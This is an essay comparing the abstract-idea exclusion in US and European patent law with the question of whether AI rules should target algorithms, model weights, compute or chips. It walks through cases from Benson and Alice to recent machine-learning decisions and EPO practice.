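# Algorithms or hardware: patent law's abstract-idea exclusion as a guide to what AI regulation should target

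## The choice a rule-maker faces, and the parts of an AI system

Patents give inventors temporary control over practical applications of ideas. In most countries, the abstract-idea exclusion prevents anyone from patenting an abstract idea in itself, and this includes mathematical methods. Legislators who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice that looks similar. An AI system consists partly of published mathematics and partly of machines that fill warehouses, and legislators can regulate either of these or something in between.

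Even if legislators agree on the AI danger they want to limit, their bill must name a regulatory target, meaning the thing, activity or person to which the legal duty attaches. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. They object that the press calls all of these bills "AI legislation" regardless of what they target.

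Governments have already tried several targets. The US has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure no model had then reached, according to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that put a duty of reasonable care on developers of high-risk decision systems. In June 2026 the US government targeted two named products, ordering Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics*, by the newsletter writer guillermopower, recounts that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from the rest in real time, so the order shut both models down worldwide. They returned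 on July 1.

### From published algorithm to running service

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute (computing power). Skilled people combine them to produce a trained model. It helps a rule-maker to follow one model through every stage and ask what exists physically, what anyone can copy for free, and who holds it.

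A language model of the kind behind a chatbot is a program that predicts the next word of a text. It starts as an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure, which researchers often publish. The Transformer, the network design behind most such models, comes from a 2017 paper. Sastry and colleagues point out that its inventors used about as much data and compute as researchers already had, so the advance lay in the method. At this stage the algorithm exists only on paper, on screens and in readers' memories. Copying it is free, and once it is published, every reader has it.

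The central step of most training methods fits on one line:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. L(w) measures how badly the network predicts its training data with those weights. The gradient ∇L(w) gives the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. A computer starts with random weights and repeats this step many times.

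The line also separates three things that public debate tends to confuse. The formula is part of the algorithm. The final values of w and the network's architecture make up the trained model, so the same algorithm yields a different model if the developer changes the data or stops earlier. Compute is the amount of arithmetic between the random start and the finished weights. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. "Compute" also means the hardware that does the arithmetic, so a rule on selling chips and a rule on the number of operations in a training run are both "compute" rules, even though they bind different people.

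Before training begins, engineers turn the published method into code. They decide how many layers the network will have, which data to use and how many times the model will see each example. The result is a set of text files on the developer's servers. A developer can keep the files secret, but an insider can easily copy them. The same is true of the data, much of which comes from the public internet.

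Chips are the first item on the path that nobody can copy. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, in data centres that draw large amounts of power. Unlike a formula, which any number of people can use at once, a chip busy with one customer's work cannot do another's. Few firms control this stage. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the leading factories need. Most developers rent the chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

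A training run is an activity, and it leaves little behind. While it lasts, it occupies chips, uses electricity and produces heat. Afterwards the chips move to the next job, and anyone who wants to repeat the run has to pay for it again. Control over the run is usually split. The developer decides what to train, while the cloud company that owns the building can see how many chips the customer is using, which type and for how long, but little of what they are computing. Developers adjust the model after the main run, for instance by training it on human ratings of its answers, and this normally takes far less compute.

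A trained model is stored as a file. If the model has 100 billion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. So the most expensive product on the path is also among the easiest to duplicate. The developer is the only one with the file until its security fails or the developer publishes it. Sastry and colleagues class trained models with data and algorithms as "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods".

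To answer users, the developer loads copies of the weights onto chips again and adds ordinary software such as a user interface and access controls. Each answer takes little computing, but there are so many that this stage uses most AI compute. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that running models, rather than training them, made up 90 percent of its workload. Users of such a service receive only outputs, and the developer can cut them off, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, because people who have downloaded them can run the model on their own machines.

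Curl and Rozenshtein sort the actors along this path into seven roles: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. Because one company may fill several roles, they recommend regulating by role, regardless of which company performs it. Google, for example, is a cloud provider, a data supplier (through YouTube), a developer and a deployer. The seven roles do not include a separate one for the researcher who publishes a method, although a rule on algorithms would reach that researcher first.

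### What a patent covers

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention. A government grants it for a limited period, generally 20 years from the filing date, and it applies only in that government's territory. The owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention, and in exchange must publish how it works. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for this field, explains the economic reason for patents in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Once knowledge is public, any number of people can use it at the same time. Without patents, competitors could therefore use an inventor's work for free, and inventors would respond by keeping their results secret.

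A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what others may not do without the owner's permission. The European Patent Office's *Case Law of the Boards of Appeal* explains that Article 84 of the European Patent Convention requires the claims to define the matter for which the applicant seeks protection.

WIPO's (2023) patent drafting manual distinguishes the claim from the invention, which exists in the inventor's mind, and from an embodiment, which is a concrete implementation of the invention. In the manual's example, an inventor thinks of the first cup with a handle and makes one out of red clay. A claim to a red clay cup with a handle would protect the embodiment, but a competitor could lawfully sell plastic cups with handles. A good drafter claims a cup with a handle, so that the patent covers such cups in any material, including those that nobody has made yet.

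Precise wording also has a drawback, because it can make a claim easy to avoid. A product infringes a claim only if it has every element listed in the claim. WIPO gives the example of a claim to a pencil with an eraser at one end and a light at the centre. A competitor who moves the light to the end of the pencil does not infringe. Drafters of AI statutes face the same problem, since a statute, like a claim, defines in words what people may not do. Firms will design around a description that is too specific, but one that is too general will restrict people who pose no danger.

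Patent applicants have good reason to prefer general claims. The manual shows how a drafter might widen a claim to "an apparatus for cooking rice" to cover cooking grains, and then cooking of any kind. If nothing stopped this widening, an applicant with a new formula could claim the formula itself, and with it every use that anyone might make of it on any machine. The tests of novelty and inventiveness would not prevent that, because a formula can be both new and inventive. Patent systems therefore need a separate test, applied before the others, to distinguish an idea from its application. Lawyers call this test patent eligibility, meaning whether something is the kind of thing that can be patented at all.

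For example, nobody can patent the discovery that radiation exists at certain wavelengths. But a method of producing X-rays is eligible for a patent, and so is a machine that uses them to inspect the inside of a body. Because methods are eligible too, an embodiment in patent law does not have to be a piece of hardware.

Countries define the boundary differently. The US statute lists four eligible categories (processes, machines, manufactures and compositions of matter), and the Congressional Research Service's *Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform* (2026) traces how the Supreme Court added exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs, among other things, but only when they are claimed "as such". Japan requires an invention to be a technical idea that uses a law of nature. The American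 justification for excluding abstract ideas is that they are the building blocks of later research, but Shahshahani (2025) replies that a patent system should reward useful building blocks.

### The analogy and its place in print

The case for carrying this boundary over to AI can be persuasive. Courts have spent well over a century separating ideas from their applications, leaving mathematics free for everyone while allowing exclusive rights over particular ways of using it. An AI algorithm is a mathematical method with many uses, most of them harmless, and a legal restriction on it would affect them all. Chips and data centres are machines. On this reasoning, if patent law leaves mathematics free and acts only on its embodiments, AI law should leave algorithms free and act on hardware. Researchers could then think, publish and teach without asking permission. The approach also looks practical,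 since inspectors can count chips but cannot withdraw a formula once people have read it. Drafters could also draw on existing case law about where ideas end.

The file of weights has no obvious place in a scheme that sorts everything into algorithms and hardware. It is as easy to copy as a formula, but it is one particular product of a costly industrial process. Much of the danger that worries legislators comes from what someone can do with the file.

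Popular versions of the argument leave patents out. In March 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument* (Hays, 2024) quotes this line alongside a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a brain is "just math" too, and so is the whole universe. The reply is fair, because if everything is mathematics, calling AI mathematics doesn't help a legislator decide what to leave unregulated. Andreessen's slogan also differs from the patent analogy in an important way, because it objects to restrictions on chips as well. guillermopower, writing about the 2026 order against Anthropic, likewise holds that nobody can restrict mathematics or recall a shared file, but is also critical of hardware rules, arguing that the only effective way to stop printed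 guns would be to treat 3D printers and their parts like firearms, and that doing so would be catastrophic.

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a commentary in the newsletter From the New World on the work of Sastry and colleagues, argues that regulating algorithms means arresting people for publishing papers or code, while limiting hardware is far easier both legally and logistically. It reaches the same conclusion as the patent-law analogy but doesn't draw on patent law.

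The closest legal parallel rests on free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment to the US Constitution likely protects model algorithms but not weights, and that hardware falls outside its scope. The paper compares chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science, but it does not infer that the science should stay free. It examines how the government might classify AI research, following the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules for nuclear research. Lawyers can evidently agree on how to divide up an AI system and still disagree about which part to control.

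Writers on patents mostly ask whether companies can patent AI inventions. The Congressional Research Service reports that some of them worry examiners will dismiss such inventions as mathematical concepts. That question leaves open what the state should do about dangerous AI methods. Nobody appears to have published a full statement of the analogy, so a fair test of it has to draw on both literatures.

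Such a test starts with where courts and patent offices draw the line, since the American and European versions differ and the slogan "mathematics is free" describes neither exactly. The next step is to ask whether the line, and the reasons for it, still make sense when the aim is to prevent harm instead of to reward inventors. A drafter can then consider each possible target in turn: algorithms, research, trained models, chips, training compute, and the uses, capabilities and developers of AI.

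## How United States law separates an abstract idea from its application

The abstract-idea exclusion is an unwritten exception to Section 101 of the Patent Act. US judges have worked out its limits one disputed patent at a time since the 1850s.

The telegraph supplied an early case. In 1854 the Supreme Court let Samuel Morse keep a claim to a process that used electromagnetism to produce distinguishable signs. It refused his eighth claim, to electromagnetism "however developed" for printing characters at a distance, because that would have covered machines that later inventors might build in entirely different ways. Lawyers call this worry preemption: a patent on a basic idea could block every later use of it. (The word does not refer here to federal law overriding state law.)

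### From binary numbers to blood tests

*Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) raised the question for computers. The inventors had a method for converting binary-coded decimal numbers into ordinary binary. Binary-coded decimal writes each decimal digit as four binary digits, so 53 becomes 0101 (5) followed by 0011 (3). In ordinary binary, 53 is 110101, or 32 + 16 + 4 + 1. The method rearranged the arithmetic a person would do by hand and took subtotals along the way.

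The inventors claimed every use of the algorithm on any general-purpose digital computer. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that such uses might range from running a train to checking drivers' licences, and rejected the claims. Because the algorithm had no substantial practical use except on a computer, a patent on running it there would in effect have been a patent on the algorithm itself. The justices added that whether to protect programs was a policy question for Congress and outside their competence.

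In Gottschalk v. Benson, the Supreme Court also wrote that when a process claim names no particular machine, the "clue" to its patentability is whether the process turns an article into a different state or thing. Tanning leather does this, unlike converting numbers.

In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), the applicant tried a narrower claim. Plants that run catalytic conversion, a chemical process, sound an alarm when temperature or pressure passes a set limit. Flook's method used a formula to keep updating that limit on a computer. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim even though it covered only this industrial use and left others free to use the formula for other purposes. The Court's leading modern opinion, *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International* (2014), cites *Flook* for the rule that an applicant cannot avoid the exclusion by confining an idea to one technological setting.

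Three years later, a rather similar claim succeeded in *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), which concerned a process for curing rubber in a mould. Manufacturers already knew the equation relating temperature to curing time, but they could not continuously measure the temperature inside the mould. Diehr's process did this with a thermocouple, a type of heat sensor, and a computer used the readings to repeatedly recalculate the remaining time. The justices later explained that the process was eligible because it improved an existing industrial process, not because it used a computer.

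Flook and Diehr both ran a formula on a computer in an industrial plant. Flook lost even though the formula was the new part of his method, while Diehr won with an old equation. New mathematics therefore does not help an applicant, who needs something new in the process that uses it. But Flook's updated alarm limit also had a practical use in a factory, so a reasonable judge could have decided both cases the same way.

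In 2008 the Federal Circuit, which hears almost all US patent appeals, turned Benson's clue into a rule. Under this machine-or-transformation test, a process was eligible for a patent only if the claim tied it to a particular machine or if it transformed an article. This is the closest US law has come to drawing the line in physical terms. Two years later, in *Bilski v. Kappos* (2010), the Supreme Court kept the test as a useful clue but ruled that it could not decide cases alone.

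Bilski still lost. The patent application described a way to hedge against changes in commodity prices by matching sets of transactions with buyers and sellers. The justices rejected it because hedging is a basic economic practice taught in any introductory finance class. One claim expressed the method as a formula, but they gave this no special weight.

*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) involved a law of nature rather than an abstract idea. When doctors treat autoimmune diseases with thiopurine drugs, the levels of certain substances in a patient's blood indicate whether the dose is too high or too low. The patent covered a method of measuring these substances and adjusting the dose. Because doctors already knew how to take the measurements, the Court thought the patent added little more than an instruction to apply this natural relationship. The Court set out a two-step test that courts now also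 use for abstract ideas.

### The two Alice steps, applied to one claim

At step one, the judge asks whether the claim is directed to a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If not, the claim is eligible. If so, the judge moves to step two and looks for an "inventive concept", an additional element or combination of elements that makes the claim amount to significantly more than a patent on the idea itself.

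Alice Corporation's patents dealt with settlement risk, the danger that only one side of a financial deal will pay. Both parties accepted claim 33 of one patent as typical. Under this claim, a supervisory institution does four things:

- It creates "shadow" credit and debit records for each party, separate from the party's real bank accounts.
- It obtains the opening balance for each record from the banks at the start of the day.
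- It adjusts the shadow records after every transaction, and allows only transactions that the party can cover.
- It sends the banks irrevocable instructions at the end of the day to carry out the permitted payments.

Suppose a firm starts the day with $1 million and agrees to pay $700,000. Its shadow record drops to $300,000. If the firm then tries to commit another $400,000, the institution refuses, so nobody is promised money the firm doesn't have.

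At step one, the U.S. Supreme Court described the claims as intermediated settlement, the use of a third party to reduce the risk of non-payment. Clearing houses have long done this, and the justices cited an 1896 study of them. Alice Corporation objected that an abstract idea should mean a truth that exists apart from human action, as in mathematics. The Court answered that hedging was not such a truth, yet Bilski had treated it as abstract. The justices saw no need to define the category because intermediated settlement and hedging were so alike. The American exclusion therefore covers much more than mathematics and has no agreed outer limit.

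At step two, the Court considered each element separately. It found that maintaining shadow accounts was electronic record-keeping, and that obtaining data, adjusting balances and sending automatic instructions were also routine uses of a computer. Taken together, the elements amounted to the same long-standing practice carried out by computer. They didn't improve the computer itself or any other technology, so the claim failed.

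The company also claimed hardware, including a data processing system with a "communications controller" and a "data storage unit". It argued that a computer exists in the physical world. The Court agreed but called this "beside the point". Almost every computer contains such parts. If naming them were enough, an applicant could patent any principle of physics or economics by adding a computer set up to apply it, and eligibility would depend on the drafter's skill with words.

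This reasoning is a problem for anyone who cites patent law as a reason to regulate machines but not mathematics. In Alice, the Court treated a claim to a machine the same way as a claim to the abstract idea, because the machine was ordinary and added nothing to the idea.

### How software got through

Almost all software runs on ordinary computers, so *Alice* might have ended software patents. The Federal Circuit prevented this in *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016). Enfish's patent covered a "self-referential" database table, in which some rows define the table's own columns. The court found the claims eligible at step one because they were directed to a better way for a computer to store data, not to a task that merely used the computer as a tool. It reasoned that much progress in computing consists of logical structures and processes with no particular physical form, and that software can improve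 a computer just as hardware can.

Later decisions extended this reasoning to patents on automatic lip synchronisation in animation, a computer memory system, virus scanning and the detection of suspicious network traffic. But the improvement has to appear in the patent's claims. In 2016 the owner of an email-filtering patent told the Federal Circuit that the invention closed a gap in protection and handled large volumes of mail. The owner lost because nothing in the claims addressed either problem.

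Enfish and Alice are consistent if eligibility depends on what the inventor improved. The new data structure in Enfish improved the computer, whereas the settlement scheme in Alice improved a business that used one. This distinction is harder to apply to machine learning, because the same training procedure can be both the tool and the thing improved.

### Machine learning in the courts

The Federal Circuit first ruled on the point in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, on April 18, 2025. Recentive had patents on using machine learning to schedule events and update the schedules in real time. It argued that it had found a unique application, in which training generated algorithms customised to the task. The Federal Circuit affirmed a district court's dismissal of the case. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the judges answered that repeated training on new data is "incident to the very nature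 of machine learning" and doesn't improve machine learning.

All ordinary training consists of repeated updates, so adding "train it repeatedly" to a claim that says "use machine learning" contributes nothing. Holland & Knight's *Top Section 101 Patent Eligibility Stories of 2025* identifies a second fault in the claims, which described a result but no mechanism for reaching it.

The court limited its ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning methods to new kinds of data and disclose no improvement to the models. Crouch (2025), in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*, reads the decision as treating generic machine learning as an abstract idea, but also quotes the judges' statement that the field may lead to eligible improvements. Recentive complained that the court had confused eligibility with novelty and obviousness. The Federal Circuit refused a rehearing in July, and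 the Supreme Court declined to take the case in December (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, 2025).

The Federal Circuit has continued this approach in 2026. In February it agreed with a New York judge that an AI-related patent belonging to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was invalid as abstract. *Fed. Circ. Won't Revive AI Patent After Alice Invalidation* (Lidgett, 2026) describes the decision as a win for Amazon, whose Alexa assistant the suit targeted. On July 7 the court decided *Dental Monitoring v. Align Technology*, about two patents on analysing orthodontic images with neural networks. Sterne Kessler treats the ruling as an extension of *Recentive* from data analytics to image analysis. The patent owner lost because the claims described deep learning only in generic terms, according to Morgan Lewis' *All Bark,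 No Bite* (2026), but the court announced no general rule against patents on deep learning. It also designated the opinion nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow it.

### The patent office takes another view

A patent application that Google filed in 2019 gave the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) a chance to take its own approach. The application concerned "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model trained on a second task loses its skill at the first because the training changes weights that the first task depended on. Google's method adjusts the weights to improve performance on the second task while protecting performance on the first.

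A well-known technique of this kind adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L(w) = L₂(w) + λ Σ sᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L₂(w) is the error on the second task, and wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the first task. The number sᵢ measures how much the first task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. Training can still change weights that mattered little to the first task, but changing the important ones adds a large penalty.

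The office's appeal board had, on its own initiative, rejected Google's claims as abstract. A review panel that included the office's new director, John Squires, overturned that rejection on September 26, 2025, in *Ex parte Desjardins*. The law firm Renner Otto's *New USPTO Director Authors Appeals Review Panel Decision Giving Hope* quotes the panel's criticism that the board had equated any machine learning with an unpatentable "algorithm" and dismissed everything else as generic computer parts.

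The panel's reasoning followed the patent office's examination procedure, which divides step one of the Alice test into two questions. An examiner first asks whether the claim sets out an abstract idea and, if it does, whether the claim as a whole integrates that idea into a practical application. A claim that integrates the idea in this way is eligible, and the examiner never reaches step two.

The panel agreed with the board on the first question, that Google's claims contained a mathematical concept, but decided the second in Google's favor. *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) explains to examiners that the application described improvements in how the model itself operates. The model learns new tasks without losing old ones, needs less storage and reduces the system's complexity. The claims reflected those improvements in the step that protects the first task. Google did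 not get its patent at that stage because a separate rejection for obviousness remained.

Desjardins is hard to reconcile with the slogan that patent law leaves algorithms free. The panel found a better training method patent-eligible, and a training method is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The method has to run on a computer, but the inventors improved the procedure rather than the machine.

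The office made the decision precedential on November 4, 2025, so its examiners and appeal board must follow it. A month later Kim, the deputy commissioner for patents, added it to the examiners' manual. Examiners must now consider whether a computer component contributes to a technical improvement before they dismiss it as generic. The application must describe the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, not merely assert it. The claim must include the steps that produce the improvement but need not state the benefit. Kim presented these instructions as consistent with existing practice.

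Holland & Knight reports that an earlier memorandum, from August 2025, directed examiners to reject a claim for ineligibility only when it was more likely than not ineligible. It also directed them to distinguish a claim that sets out an abstract idea from one that merely involves an idea, as nearly all inventions do.

The appeal board applied the new approach in *Ex parte Carmody* on December 30, 2025. The law firm Fish & Richardson describes the claims as AI-based business methods, the kind of subject that failed in *Bilski* and *Alice*, but the board found them eligible. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026), the patent lawyer Matthew Carey attributes the result to a modular architecture with defined training datasets and interchangeable models, which improved how the system worked.

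### Why the two bodies diverge

Recentive and Desjardins are compatible in principle, because the court left open the possibility of patenting improvements to machine learning and the panel found such an improvement. But the law firm Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) describes Recentive as stricter and says future cases will show whether the court and the patent office align. Holland & Knight expects applicants to fare better in examination than in litigation, at least with claims that describe results more than mechanisms.

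Whether a claim counts as an abstract idea depends largely on how generally one reads it. If a judge summarizes Carmody's invention as "use machine learning for a business task", it looks like Recentive's. An examiner who follows the new manual has to consider the separate models and datasets, and may find a technical improvement there. No formula determines which summary is right. The Court had the same choice in Alice. It could have focused on the shadow records, but it described the whole arrangement as a clearing house.

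The patent office and the Federal Circuit also see different cases. An applicant whom the office turns down can appeal to the court. In October 2026 the court upheld the rejection of a computerised method for bartering groceries and other goods for silver and gold (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Rejection of Pro Se Applicant’s Bartering Method*). The case also shows that the office still rejects some software claims. But when an examiner allows a claim, there is usually nobody to appeal. The court may not see the patent until its owner sues someone, perhaps years later, and the office's guidance does not bind the judges. An AI company can therefore lose a patent that the office considers sound the first time it tries to enforce it.

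The Supreme Court could resolve the difference but has shown no wish to. On November 16, 2026, it denied two more petitions about the Federal Circuit's treatment of computer-related inventions, according to Brachmann's *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (2026).

### Can anyone predict the result?

A line that experts cannot apply consistently would be a poor model for a statute. The best measurements of this consistency come from economists at the patent office. *Adjusting to Alice* (Toole and Pairolero, 2020) compared 33 areas of technology affected by the Alice decision with a control group of other technologies. It recorded whether the first office action, the examiner's initial written response to an application, contained a rejection for ineligibility.

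They also measured uncertainty, defined as variation between examiners in the same field. If one examiner rejects 20 percent of applications as ineligible and a colleague rejects 60 percent, an applicant's chances depend heavily on which of them reviews the application. The assignment matters less if both reject 40 percent.

| Period | Likelihood of an eligibility rejection | Variation between examiners |
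|---|---|---|
| 18 months after the Alice decision (June 2014) | up 31% | up 26% |
| First year after new office guidance (January 2019) | down 25% | down 44% |

Variation in the affected fields began to fall after the office issued a memorandum in 2018. It also fell in the control group of other technologies, so the USPTO's *Adjusting to Alice* (2020) attributes no distinct effect to that memorandum. After the 2019 guidance, the affected fields improved much more than the control group. This is good evidence that detailed instructions can make a vague legal test more uniform in practice.

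The study is weaker evidence that the test itself is predictable. Part of the improvement may only reflect a general fall in rejections. If every examiner had cut rejections by a quarter, the gaps between their rates would also have shrunk by a quarter, even if they agreed no more than before about where the line lies. The rise after Alice is open to the same doubt. The study also covers only examiners' first responses, not final decisions. It measures whether examiners agree with one another, and a court may still disagree with them later. The gap between Desjardins and Recentive suggests that a patent office can become more consistent while moving away from the courts.

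Judges also disagree with one another. When the Federal Circuit heard Alice's case, seven of the ten judges found the method claims ineligible, but the court split five to five on the claims to a computer system. Some of the dissenters thought that hardware programmed to solve a complex problem was enough for eligibility. In September 2026, the Federal Circuit reversed a district court that had found patent claims on calculating profitability eligible (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*). In July, it had partially reversed a district court's ruling of ineligibility, reviving part of a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*).

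Reversals attract attention and may make the law look more erratic than it is. The Federal Circuit upheld several other findings of ineligibility in the same autumn. In September it sided with Google and YouTube over internet advertising patents (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Section 101 Dismissal for Google Over Internet Advertising Patents*). In October Hulu won a similar case about advertising technology (McDermott, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Win for Hulu Due to Ineligibility of Digital Ad Tech*). Two days later the court ruled against a patent on treating patients through remote devices (Esfandiari, 2026, *Federal Circuit Affirms Section 101 Dismissal Over Method for Treating Patients*). A lawyer could probably have predicted most of these results. The hard cases are those in which an inventor says that the software itself works better, and they include many AI inventions.

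Critics have complained about the test for years. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service recorded objections that it is vague and hard to administer, and cited an article by Paul Michel, a former Federal Circuit judge, who called the case law "subjective" and "indeterminate". Defenders accept some vagueness partly because the test lets a court dismiss a weak patent suit early, before the defendant has spent much on lawyers.

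### The bill in Congress

The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would replace the judge-made exceptions with statutory exclusions. According to Holland & Knight, it would exclude processes that are "substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural, or artistic", but it contains language that could keep a process eligible if nobody can practically perform it without a machine. Needing a computer might therefore help an applicant, whereas the presence of one doesn't help under the Supreme Court's test in Alice. Judges would have to decide a question that Alice had set aside, namely when a task that people could in theory do by hand is impractical without a computer.

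At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the bill in October 2025, supporters argued that uncertainty discourages investment, particularly in medical diagnostics and AI, while critics feared the bill would lead to many low-quality patents. *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility* (Osenga, 2026), which urges Congress to act, notes that the bill came before the Senate Judiciary Committee again in July 2026. Several senators strongly supported it at the hearing, but Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs* reports that others seemed worried about its effect on healthcare costs. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

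## How Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia draw the same line

European governments wrote their abstract-idea exclusion into a treaty, the European Patent Convention. The treaty also set up the European Patent Office (EPO), which examines applications for the member countries. An applicant who loses can go to one of the office's boards of appeal, and an Enlarged Board of Appeal rules on questions on which the boards disagree.

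Under Article 52(1), the office grants patents for inventions "in all fields of technology" if they are new, involve an inventive step and have an industrial use. An invention involves an inventive step if it would not have been obvious to a specialist in the field. Article 52(2) lists things that do not count as inventions:

- discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods
- aesthetic creations
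- rules or methods for mental tasks, games and business, as well as computer programs
- presentations of information

Article 52(3) then narrows the list. It excludes these things only to the extent that a patent or application relates to them "as such".

Most software disputes in Europe depend on how the words "as such" are read. On a strict reading, a claim to an ordinary computer running a new formula relates to a mathematical method as such, because the formula is all the inventor has added to what people already knew. On a generous reading, the claim is to a computer, which is not on the list of exclusions. The EPO began near the strict reading and moved to the generous one. British courts kept to a version of the strict reading until February 2026.

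### From VICOM to G 1/19

The early leading case, *VICOM* (1986), concerned digital images. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, and a filter sharpens or smooths it by replacing each number with a weighted sum of its neighbours. VICOM's method made several passes with a small filter instead of one pass with a large one. A nine-by-nine filter needs 81 multiplications per pixel, while four passes with a three-by-three filter cover the same area with only 4 × 9 = 36.

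The office had refused the application as a mathematical method, but the board of appeal disagreed. It reasoned that a mathematical method turns numbers into other numbers, whereas a technical process uses the method to change a physical entity. The board counted a picture stored as an electrical signal as a physical entity. It asked what the claim as a whole added to existing knowledge, and found that contribution technical.

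The board also saw no reason to treat an invention differently when an engineer builds it in circuits instead of writing it as software. In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, UK Supreme Court justices Briggs and Leggatt (2026) quote the board's remark that the choice between the two "is not of an essential nature". So European patent law rejected a simple division between hardware and software almost from the start.

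*Hitachi* (2004) changed the eligibility test. Hitachi had designed an online auction in which bidders submit their preferred and maximum prices in advance, so that slow connections don't put anyone at a disadvantage. The board held that any claim involving technical means counts as a claim to an invention, however ordinary those means are, so even writing with pen and paper qualifies. Lawyers call this the "any hardware" approach.

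Hitachi still did not get its patent. Slow connections are a technical problem, but Hitachi had avoided it by changing the rules of the auction, which are a business method. The remaining features were an ordinary computer network, which was not inventive.

The board could refuse the claim this way because of *Comvik*, a 2002 decision about mobile phones. Comvik's SIM card carried two identities so that a user could get separate bills for private and business calls. The board ruled that only features contributing to an invention's technical character can support an inventive step. It also allowed an examiner to include a non-technical aim in the problem the invention is meant to solve. The board therefore asked whether a telephone engineer, told that the customer wanted two bills, would have found the solution obvious.

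Framing the problem this way prevents an applicant from getting credit for a clever business idea. The engineer receives the idea as an instruction, and the examiner assesses only how the engineer carries it out.

Briggs and Leggatt recount that in 2006 the UK Court of Appeal called the EPO's practice of treating excluded matter as if it were already known "not intellectually honest". An EPO board replied a month later in *Duns*, a case about estimating sales, that it does not disregard all non-technical features. The examiner counts a formula if it interacts with the technical parts of a claim to solve a technical problem, and otherwise disregards it.

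The Enlarged Board endorsed all of this in *G 1/19* in March 2021. The patent application, from Bentley Systems, described software that simulates how pedestrians move through a building, so that architects can test a design before construction. The Enlarged Board decided that a simulation can solve a technical problem even when the applicant claims it on its own. The simulation must have a technical effect beyond the fact that a computer is running it, and the same applies when engineers use it to check a design. Drawing on technical principles, such as the physics of the thing it represents, is not enough. A simulation whose output merely predicts how a system would behave will usually fail this test, but it has a much better chance if the claim limits the use of that output to controlling a machine.

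The Enlarged Board acknowledged that the office's approach had made eligibility easier to establish and inventive step harder. It described an "intermediate step" between the two tests, in which the examiner checks each feature of the claim and keeps those that contribute to the invention's technical character. The examiner may discard a piece of hardware at this step because it has no technical function in the invention, but keep a piece of mathematics.

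### One machine-learning claim through both hurdles

Suppose that a company claims a heart monitor with these features:

- (a) electrodes that record a patient's heartbeat
- (b) a processor running a neural network that labels each beat as regular or irregular
- (c) training in which a missed irregular beat counts as ten times as large an error as a false alarm
- (d) a screen that displays the result in the hospital's corporate colours

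At the first hurdle, the examiner looks for technical means. The electrodes, processor and screen are all hardware, so the claim is to an invention. A claim to "a neural network" alone could fail here. *3.3 Mathematical methods*, part of the EPO's guidelines for examiners, describes machine-learning models as abstract and mathematical in themselves, whether or not they can be trained. It adds that the term "neural network" does not necessarily imply a technical means.

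In the intermediate step, the electrodes count as contributing to the technical character because they supply the measurements. The network is mathematics, but it interacts with those measurements to detect a medical condition, and the EPO gives almost exactly this use as an example of a technical contribution. The training in (c) should also count, since the guidelines include training steps that support a technical purpose, and here they make the monitor less likely to miss a dangerous rhythm. The corporate colours are excluded because they make no technical contribution.

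At the second hurdle, the examiner compares the remaining features with earlier devices. If existing monitors already use neural networks, (a) and (b) are old and the patent depends on (c). The examiner then asks whether a specialist who wanted fewer missed beats would have thought of penalising them more heavily. This is a well-known technique, so the claim may well fail as obvious, even though the mathematics was technical enough for the examiner to consider.

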